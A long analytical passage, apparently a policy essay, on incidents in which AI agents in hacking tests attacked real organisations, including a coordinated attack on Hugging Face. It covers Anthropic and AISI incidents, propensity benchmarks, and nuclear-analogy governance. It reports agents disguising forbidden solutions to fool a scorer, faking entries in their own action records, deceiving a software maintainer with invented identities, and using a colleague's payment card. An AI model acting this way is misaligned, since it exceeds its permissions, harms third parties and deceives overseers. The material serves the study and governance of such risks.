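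The agents already had the answers by then, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check whether they had used the permitted flaw. They spent days looking for ways to make a forbidden solution pass as a permitted one, and they hoped that Hugging Face held records of earlier attempts that would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI was not running any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they had.

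METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 66 wanted shared computers or login details. The scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels carefully, and the two main motives were often hard to tell apart. Its conclusion is still plausible, because many of the agents were already confident that their task was impossible, and if they were right, there was no honest solution to steal.

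Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. One agent stayed out because it judged the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulation, and the agent that proposed the plan complied. METR found no agent that tried to alert a human.

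### Planning, or a test gone wrong

This looks a lot like the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. The agents were trying to pass a test, identified a break-in as something that might help, and collected access and tools that would be useful for many different tasks. The goal of a good score was enough to lead to this behaviour, without any hatred of Hugging Face or larger ambition.

The computer scientist Cal Newport regards the attack as a test that went wrong, and there are good reasons to agree. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks, let some run for days, and connected them through a shared service that didn't isolate them from one another. The attack would probably not have happened if the tasks had been solvable and the agents properly isolated.

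The two readings are compatible, though. A student given an impossible exam question can leave it blank, complain, or break into the examiner's office. The impossible question explains why the student was stuck, but not why he chose to break in.

Some of the agents' behaviour fits neither reading well. Several agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the others. One went ahead after another agent had asked it to accept "permadeath". An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little to gain from this, although some thought they had already spoiled their chances. Many also joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them. An OpenAI researcher suggested a simpler explanation, that the agents worked together because training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. That fits Breunig's argument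 that developers had built the habits behind the attack.

METR's account is limited because its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model themselves. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to read the records. The investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, which METR considers one of the central questions about such incidents, according to The Decoder.

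### Incidents at Anthropic and AISI

In September Anthropic assessed four incidents of its own. Each began with a test in which a Claude model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to give up, but the command for doing so didn't work, and it broke into another organisation's machine.
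- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was nearly identical to that of the fictional one.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test shut it down on schedule. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated system.
- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and then used leaked login details to enter a security company's database.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the three cases known at the time as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic has since withdrawn that reading. When it showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from that model's incident, one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that it was dealing with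 real systems only three times, or in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic now thinks that Mythos 5 interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue. The company found no sign of a goal beyond the task in any of the incidents.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking exercise. In ten of these, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 attempts, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

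The agent apparently deceived people because that might get the code accepted. The deception was therefore a means of completing the task, although AISI writes that it emerged "as a by-product of pursuing the task". The ability to deceive may still have been a by-product of training. The security writer Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way that nobody wanted.

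### Hacking was already part of the task

All of these agents were taking hacking tests, usually with some safeguards switched off. They used the method they had been assigned, but on the wrong target. Doing so was still wrong, but it is a much smaller step than turning to hacking during a harmless task, which these incidents don't show.

The instructions were often poor too. Anthropic didn't specify which systems were off limits in any of its four prompts. AISI hadn't told its agents to leave real people alone, and some of its prompts misled them into believing that no permitted solution existed. Poor instructions can't be the whole explanation, because some of AISI's agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed to solve the exercise properly, and the ExploitGym agents knew the rules.

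Serious attacks seem to be rare outside hacking tests. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, including many tests and training tasks unrelated to hacking. It flagged 9.2 million for possible signs of internet access. A second search of those found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious. However, a Claude model did most of the reading, and the records came from Anthropic's internal work, not from customers.

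Minor misconduct in ordinary tasks is easier to find. In one training task, Mythos 5 had to buy a ticket but had no payment card, so it used a colleague's, reasoning that this was fine in a sandbox. The setting was simulated, but in other cases models wrongly assumed that the real internet was simulated too. The Next Web's *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* reports that every leading model AISI had recently tested for cheating cheated.

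Anthropic also ran a test that largely avoids the confound. It built simulated jobs in software engineering, data work and system administration that an agent could finish only by bypassing a security boundary. Nobody asked the agent to hack anything. The table compares the results with those from a simulated hacking exercise that had no permitted solution.

| What Anthropic counted | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
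|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking exercise: runs with a severely harmful action | 27% | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Ordinary programming jobs: runs in which the model tried to cross the boundary | 70% | 59% | 15% | 0% |

Some agents therefore use forbidden means in ordinary programming work. But trying to get past a barrier is much less serious than attacking a company. The AI system that ran these tests was also meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in normal use.

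Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, yet it was much less likely to misbehave in either test. Training probably accounts for much of the difference. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, and the training for one included tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish. The company released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, and now considers that choice a mistake.

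### A habit or a choice

If an agent breaks in as a means to an end, it should be less likely to do so when the break-in wouldn't help or when there is an easier alternative. If the break-in is a habit from training, it should depend more on what training rewarded and on superficial cues, and the agent may continue even after breaking in has stopped making sense. Anthropic tested this by returning to points in the incidents, changing one thing, and letting the model continue.

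The research model behaved as though the attack was a means to an end. Anthropic offered it a way to end the task without penalty if the test had broken down. When this offer was in place at the time the model discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up every time within four turns. We would expect this from the hub example in the section on instrumental convergence, since a penalty-free alternative removed the reason for the risky option.

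Opus 4.7 also responded to reasons, but mainly to those about permission. It continued to engage with the real company in 69% of reruns, including those in which it only read pages. Extra evidence that the company was real barely changed the figure (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and a direct instruction from the user reduced it to zero.

Mythos 5 seemed to act more out of habit. A reminder to stay within the task stopped it 90% of the time when it had just read the reminder, but only 40% of the time after three more turns, even though neither the rule nor the usefulness of the attack had changed. Anthropic suspects that a model's own recent activity makes it more likely to continue what it was doing.

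The best evidence for habit comes from a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of eight released Claude models, including Opus 4.8, attacked in any run. Anthropic had also trained a variant of Opus 4.8 in settings that encouraged reward hacking (getting a high score in ways the developers did not intend). This variant attacked in 38% of runs. The comparison shows that training can create the tendency in a model that otherwise lacks it, but it does not show that OpenAI's agents acquired it in the same way.

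The distinction between habit and planning may be less sharp than it sounds, because training that rewards results and ignores methods could teach a model to look for whatever works, making planning itself a habit. A better experiment would take pairs of models with known differences in training and vary how useful the forbidden method was. If a model kept breaking in when it had nothing to gain, it would be acting from habit. If it broke in more often when the expected benefit was higher, it would be choosing the break-in as a means, however it had learned to do so.

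### Whether agents acquired new abilities

The instrumental view also predicts that agents will acquire dangerous abilities they don't yet have. There is much less evidence for this, because the models in these incidents mostly used skills they already had. They did look for resources, though. Mythos 5, for example, searched for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to open an account.

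The Hugging Face agents came closest to acquiring a new ability. Over a few days, some agents published methods for faking parts of the record of their own actions, and others improved on them. METR found faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, and all of these entries were small tests. It believes the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability could not have reached alone.

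This is a bit like Henrich's account of human technology. No agent became more intelligent, but knowledge accumulated on the board, where newcomers could use it. The ability depended on the group and its tools, so a new copy of the model without access to the board would not have had it. Leaving a skill out of a model may therefore give less protection when many copies can work together and keep notes.

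The agents did all of this to complete hacking tests. In none of the incidents did an agent teach itself biology or weapons design to help with an unrelated job. We would expect this if agents find hacking much more useful than a pathogen, but a few hacking tests can hardly confirm it.

### Controlled tests of propensity

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. They gave each model simulated tools, so its own skill at hacking or biology hardly mattered. In every scenario, the model could use a safe tool or a harmful one. They told the model that both would complete the task but that the harmful one was forbidden. The safe tool then returned an error every time, while the model received increasingly urgent messages about pressures such as deadlines, shortages or the prospect of more autonomy.

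The benchmark combines 979 scenarios with six kinds of pressure to make 5,874 tasks in hacking, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system spreading or preserving itself). Under pressure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a propensity score of 79.0%, the highest of the models tested. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 15.8% when the harmful tool had an alarming name, but 59.3% when it had a harmless-sounding one. The tool's function and the warnings about its consequences were the same. An agent that weighed consequences would have ignored the name, so this is good evidence that o4-mini's caution was partly a learned response to certain words.

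Because the safe tool never works, a model can finish the task only by breaking the rule. The scores therefore show how models behave when they can't finish a task honestly, as many of the ExploitGym agents couldn't, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work. The models also received the dangerous tools ready-made, so the study can't show whether they would have looked for them.

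Sehwag and colleagues describe general capability as "largely decoupled" from propensity. The correlation between general ability and safe behaviour was only about 0.10, so differences in ability accounted for about 1% of the variation in safety. This estimate is rough because it comes from so few models, all of which are now old. Even so, the relationship is far weaker than the close one Ren and colleagues found between general ability and hazardous knowledge.

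In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) looked more directly for instrumental behaviour. They put 23 models in 11 simulated environments and randomly switched 12 features on and off, in more than 600,000 runs. They measured how each feature affected unauthorised actions, such as deleting messages that proposed restricting the AI. Six features, such as a threat to the model's continued operation and whether humans were monitoring it, were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing its own goals. The other six included the date and explicit instructions to behave well.

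Strategic and non-strategic features each explained about half of the changes in behaviour. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, reports that the most influential strategic features were giving the model an explicit goal and implying that the humans had different aims. Each multiplied the odds of an unauthorised action by roughly 1.5, which would raise a model's rate of misbehaviour from 10% of runs to about 14%.

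This moderately supports the instrumental view, because the models responded to incentives in the direction it predicts. But AISI acknowledges that the even split depends partly on which features the researchers chose. Telling a model not to do things humans would disapprove of also had a fairly large effect. A conflict of goals might also have made the option of deletion more noticeable, without the model wanting anything.

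Overall, the importance of strategic features did not change as models became more capable, although more capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to conflicting goals. Together with the PropensityBench results, this suggests that greater capability alone does not make a model much more or less inclined to misbehave.

The danger can grow even if agents become no more inclined to use dangerous means, because their attempts may succeed more often. Suppose an agent attempts a break-in on 1 task in 1,000. If 5% of its attempts succeed, it will break in about 50 times in a million tasks. A successor that tries equally often but succeeds 70% of the time will break in about 700 times.

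## What the nuclear comparison shows about AI, and the rules it suggests

People who write about controlling AI often take nuclear technology as their model, although an AI agent can attempt a break-in that nobody asked for and an atomic bomb does nothing until somebody sets it off. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She argues that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because it helps to know in advance that a policy that worked for uranium would probably fail for software.

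The last column of the table shows how each difference affects the view that dangerous abilities are a by-product of general intelligence.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | AI | Effect on the by-product view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | Chemists discovered fission by accident | Companies plan their models and choose the training | Weakens it, because developers could choose differently |
| Main input | Every bomb needs scarce material | Anyone who has a trained model can copy it | Strengthens it for hacking, much less for biology |
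| Range of uses | A bomb has practically one use | One model can do thousands of jobs | Strengthens it |
| Builders | Governments that wanted a weapon | Mostly companies that want customers | Strengthens it slightly |
| Verification | Inspectors can measure uranium and plutonium | Outsiders can rarely see the training tasks | No effect, but makes it harder to check |
| Aims | A bomb has none | An agent works towards a goal and may use dangerous means | No effect, but supports the instrumental view |

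### From fission to software

AI abilities look less inevitable than fission was, because developers can influence what their models learn, while Hahn and Strassmann could not choose whether uranium splits. Anthropic, for example, left security tasks out of Opus 5's training. But turning fission into a weapon took more extra work than producing a model that can hack. The United States had to build Oak Ridge specially for the bomb, whereas a company that trains a model to program gets much of the ability to hack from the same training.

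Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that AI has no input as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium. Governments that knew the physics of nuclear weapons still had to make a separate, expensive decision to obtain the material. An AI model may be able to hack before anybody has considered whether they want it to. Biology is closer to the nuclear case, because someone with a good plan for making a virus still needs a laboratory, supplies and practical skill.

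A general-purpose model is more like an enrichment plant than a bomb, since the plant has ordinary uses but also makes a weapon easier to build. But an enrichment plant makes only one product, while people want better models for many harmless reasons. Horowitz and Kahn add that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. There may never be an obvious moment, like the first nuclear test, when a model becomes dangerous.

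Nuclear technology had no clear boundaries either. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* points out that most proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ends. Governments negotiated that boundary. The 2015 agreement with Iran, for example, capped enrichment at 3.67%, a level suited to power stations, although there is no physical threshold between 3.67% and 4% at which enrichment becomes dangerous.

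Commercial motives make it more likely that dangerous capabilities are side effects, because few of an AI company's customers are looking for exploits. This only weakly supports the by-product view, since a company can pursue a dangerous ability as deliberately as an army can, and OpenAI does have customers for its security models.

It is difficult to check what a company aimed for, because software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material, which inspectors can weigh and sample. Hatz discusses a more hopeful argument by Mauricio Baker that verifying an AI treaty might be manageable if inspectors focus on chips. By counting chips, inspectors could detect a large training run, but they could not tell whether the model had practised writing exploits, so they could not settle whether the resulting skill was a by-product.

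The nuclear comparison is most misleading about how an actor forms the aim of using a dangerous capability. Restraint worked for countries that had the means to build a bomb because their leaders could stop and think before deciding whether to build one. An AI agent that already knows how to break into a server can do so within minutes of meeting an obstacle, without any person deciding that it should.

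### Deterrence by sabotage

The most ambitious use of the comparison is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that a state racing to build superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it would endanger everyone if it lost control of the system and could dominate the other states if it kept control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it succeeded. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to try. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

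Sabotage might begin with spying and hidden interference in training, then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and eventually to missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage to be fairly easy, because large data centres are easy to spot and hard to defend. Building one underground could take three to five times as long. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

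The penalty under MAIM is much smaller than under nuclear deterrence. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a state and having its project wrecked is worth −10. If the probability of sabotage is q, the attempt is worth 100(1 − q) − 10q on average, which stays positive until q reaches about 91%. A nuclear first strike might also be worth 100, but if suffering retaliation is worth −1,000, a retaliation probability of about 9% is enough to deter the strike. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that when the prize is large, the threat of sabotage deters a state only if sabotage is almost certain. States could also threaten other targets, as Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, but that would increase the danger of war.

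MAIM would also be hard to apply to abilities that arise as by-products. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten only destabilising projects and to spare data centres that run consumer services. But inspectors watching Anthropic train Mythos Preview would presumably have seen a company training a model to write better code. If the by-product view is right, almost any leading commercial project might produce an ability that alarms a rival. The distinction works better for the project Hendrycks and colleagues fear most, one that uses AI to improve AI rapidly, because inspectors could look for huge numbers of chips being used for research instead of serving customers.

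Terrorists are harder to deter, so Hendrycks and colleagues would try to keep dangerous AI away from them. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track fissile material, and companies would guard their model weights and check who was using their most capable systems. The parallel with uranium is weakest for stolen weights. The Soviet Union could not use a stolen bomb design until it had built an enormous industry, but someone who steals a model needs only enough chips to run it, far fewer than were needed to train it.

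### Capability without power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the comparison with nuclear weapons is mostly a mistake. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they separate capability from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. Like Henrich, they attribute human power mainly to accumulated knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep growing but deny that power has to follow, since people can decide what a system may do, what it can reach and who checks its work.

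For accidents, they prefer a comparison with nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons, but not power stations. A country that neglected safety would have suffered much of the damage itself. The attack on Hugging Face doesn't fit this comparison very well, because OpenAI ran the test and another company was the victim.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone would give much power to a system that takes instructions too literally. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. Anthropic's experience is mixed evidence for this. The company chose the more usable of two versions of Mythos 5 over the safer one. It later improved matters with Mythos 5.1, roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but only after Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's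 database.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about misuse is stronger. Suppose a criminal uses a model to read public profiles, choose an employee to deceive and write a friendly email. Each task is harmless by itself, and the model has no information that would distinguish fraud from advertising. They conclude that the main defences must be downstream of the model, for example in email filters, secure browsers and checks on people who order dangerous biological materials.

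This is close to the by-product view, because it treats a harmful ability as a combination of harmless ones that nobody could remove separately. It is convincing for fraud but less so for biology, where researchers have kept specialised knowledge out of small models with little damage to their other abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor nevertheless include removing dual-use abilities among the measures they think usually make society less resilient.

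The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) argues that attempts to stop dangerous AI from spreading can gain only a few months. Other estimates are slightly longer. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy brief written after Mythos Preview was announced, put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gives a similar figure for the lag in hacking ability of models that anyone can download.

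Seven months is short compared with the four years between the first American and Soviet bombs, but it could still be valuable. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations running industrial equipment installed security updates at least monthly. A water company that updates every three months would have two chances to update before attackers got a comparable model. After that, its schedule would be too slow, because the average time between the publication of a flaw and its confirmed use in an attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026.

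Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right to stress downstream defences, but those defences take time to build, and restricting access is one way to gain that time. They accept that restrictions might help in the short run. They also concede that the American government has done little to strengthen its defences, so relying on defences alone is rather optimistic.

### Fertiliser and encryption

Nitrogen fixation may be a better comparison than the bomb. In 1909 the chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical way to make ammonia from hydrogen and the nitrogen in air, and by 1913 the company BASF was producing it industrially. Ammonia is the basis of most artificial fertiliser, which helps feed roughly half the people alive today. It is also a starting point for explosives. When a British blockade cut Germany off from Chilean nitrates during the First World War, the new industry kept the German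 army supplied with ammunition.

Anyone who could make the fertiliser had most of what they needed to make the explosives. In that sense the danger was inseparable from the benefit, much as hacking may be inseparable from programming. Germany still had to decide to turn ammonia into munitions, but this was unsurprising because there was already demand for explosives. Governments have since accepted the danger and let factories make ammonia in vast quantities, though many restrict who can buy the fertilisers best suited to making bombs.

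Encryption is closer to AI in another way, because it is software that anyone can copy. The American government once restricted its export, proposed that all encryption include a way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Protesters printed the code of one algorithm on T-shirts. Narayanan and Kapoor recount how court rulings and policy changes eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online shopping and banking.

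This history is a good reason to doubt that governments can contain software for long. It is a poor guide to the danger, because encryption mainly protects people, while an exploit mainly gets past protection. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of automatic tools for finding software flaws is more relevant. For years, these tools have searched programs on a scale no person could match. Anyone could download them, yet they mostly helped defenders, who had better access to the programs and spent more on the tools. AI could also end up mostly helping defenders, but the older tools could not plan an attack and carry it out.

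### Rules about purpose

If people mostly build dangerous abilities on purpose, the law should focus on purposes. The treaties on chemical and biological weapons already do this, through a rule called the general purpose criterion. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, explains that this includes chemicals that the treaty doesn't list. For example, a waterworks may keep chlorine to purify water, but the same chlorine is a chemical weapon if someone intends to gas people with it.

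The criterion covers newly invented chemicals well. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals' model proposed thousands of molecules that were predicted to be poisonous and that no treaty names, but making any of them to kill people would be illegal. Enforcement is harder because inspectors mostly monitor the chemicals the treaty lists. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a group of its scientific advisers, warns that thousands of chemicals related to known weapons may be just as lethal but fall outside current controls, even though the treaty bans them as weapons.

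The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a similar criterion but no inspectors. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a meeting of its members that the treaty provides no way to verify compliance, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. Governments have argued over verification for about 25 years. According to CBW Events, which follows the talks, they now agree that a review conference in 2027 should set up a working group on compliance and verification.

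A rule based on purpose would fit Anthropic's decision to avoid training Sonnet 4.5 to write malware. It would be much harder to apply to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to combine exploits in order to help defenders. Looking at quantities, as the chemical treaty does, would not help, because a single model, unlike a drum of chlorine, can assist a hospital and a thief at the same time. The rule would have to apply to each use, which is roughly what OpenAI does when it checks who its customers are.

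A company that gets a dangerous ability as a side effect may never have had a forbidden purpose. For example, there is no sign that the people who ran OpenAI's test wanted their agents to attack Hugging Face. A ban on hostile purposes would not have applied to them, although a law against carelessness might have.

### Rules about capability and computing power

If danger comes with general ability, regulators should look at what a model can do, whatever its developer intended. Nobody can test a model before it exists, so lawmakers often use the amount of computation used in training as a substitute for test results. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the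 European Commission's power to fine companies that neglect them began a year later.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden used the same figure in a 2023 order that required companies to report on their largest models, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Biden's order also set a threshold of only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, which was sensible because a narrow model can be dangerous without being large.

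A company can estimate its computation before training starts, which makes these rules fairly easy to follow. But the same amount of computation produces more ability every year. Suppose developers need only a third as much computation each year as the year before to reach a given level of ability. If a model took 10^26 operations to train, an equally able one would take about 3.7 × 10^24 three years later, below both the European and Californian thresholds. Lawmakers can lower the thresholds, but then the rules will apply to many more harmless models.

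Companies' own thresholds are based directly on what a model can do. OpenAI rates models as "High" or "Critical" in hacking, and Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. These ratings apply whether or not anyone trained the model for the ability, so this approach suits the by-product view best. The weakness is that the company selling the model chooses the threshold, does much of the testing and decides what to do about the result. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely despite its "Critical" rating, while Anthropic still judges that its own models fall short of its higher biological threshold.

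The OPCW's advisers discuss similar tests for programs that design molecules or plan how to make them. Before release, developers could check whether such a program would give substantial help to someone making a weapon. They could also ask users to identify themselves before using its most advanced functions. These measures would cover narrow tools that use far too little computation to reach any threshold based on it.

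### Rules about materials

If materials are the bottleneck, rules should apply to materials. In 1946, the United States made the most radical proposal of this kind, suggesting that an international body control the raw materials for nuclear weapons and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Hatz cites this as a warning to anyone designing AI rules that would make one country's lead permanent.

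Governments settled for inspections. Countries that join the Nonproliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keep track of their nuclear material, and almost all of them have the required agreements in place. Inspectors aim to notice within about a month if enough fresh, weapons-usable material for one bomb goes missing, and within a year if the material would first need further enrichment. They can do this without working out what a government intends, but they need access to its nuclear sites. Iran suspended cooperation after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the agency lost track of the country's enriched uranium.

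Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Guterres both suggested in 2023 that AI might need an agency like the IAEA. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, replied that the technologies were too different. Governments have not created such an agency. The nearest equivalent to uranium is the advanced chip. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that training a leading model requires large numbers of these chips, which few organisations have.

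The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, mainly to slow down China. Horowitz and Kahn note that smugglers have reportedly got large numbers of them into China anyway, and they expect Chinese companies to learn to make comparable ones. A shortage of chips also leaves a country with less AI for everything, including medicine and software repair, whereas a country that can't enrich uranium can still generate electricity in other ways. The more closely dangerous abilities are tied to general ability, the harder it is to limit chips without also losing useful AI.

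Controls on materials make most sense for biology and chemistry, because an attacker has to obtain physical supplies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA better and tracking dangerous materials more closely, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI. But this obstacle may weaken. The OPCW's advisers describe cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet and automated equipment carries them out. With AI to plan the work, a customer could in principle obtain a complex molecule without handling any of the ingredients, so records of chemical purchases would give an incomplete picture. Automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, but the advisers want the OPCW to monitor them now, and they suggest that the laboratories verify users and log their orders.

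### American policy in 2026

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic decided for itself which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Narayanan and Kapoor mention rumours at the time of a presidential order on pre-release testing, which came in June. The order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it included a disclaimer that it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

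The government had used a law designed mainly for goods to control a general-purpose model, presumably because of what the model could do. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it is precautionary, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The withdrawal seems to meet all three conditions. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer Congress to pay for better defences, which would be slower but more accountable.

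OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only weeks later, so the government had good reason to worry about such models. But a licensing system for new releases would probably not have prevented that attack, because it happened during OpenAI's own testing, mostly with a model the company never meant to release. Outside auditors might be more likely to spot such a problem, if they can see what companies do internally. Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have agreed to hire auditors by the end of December.
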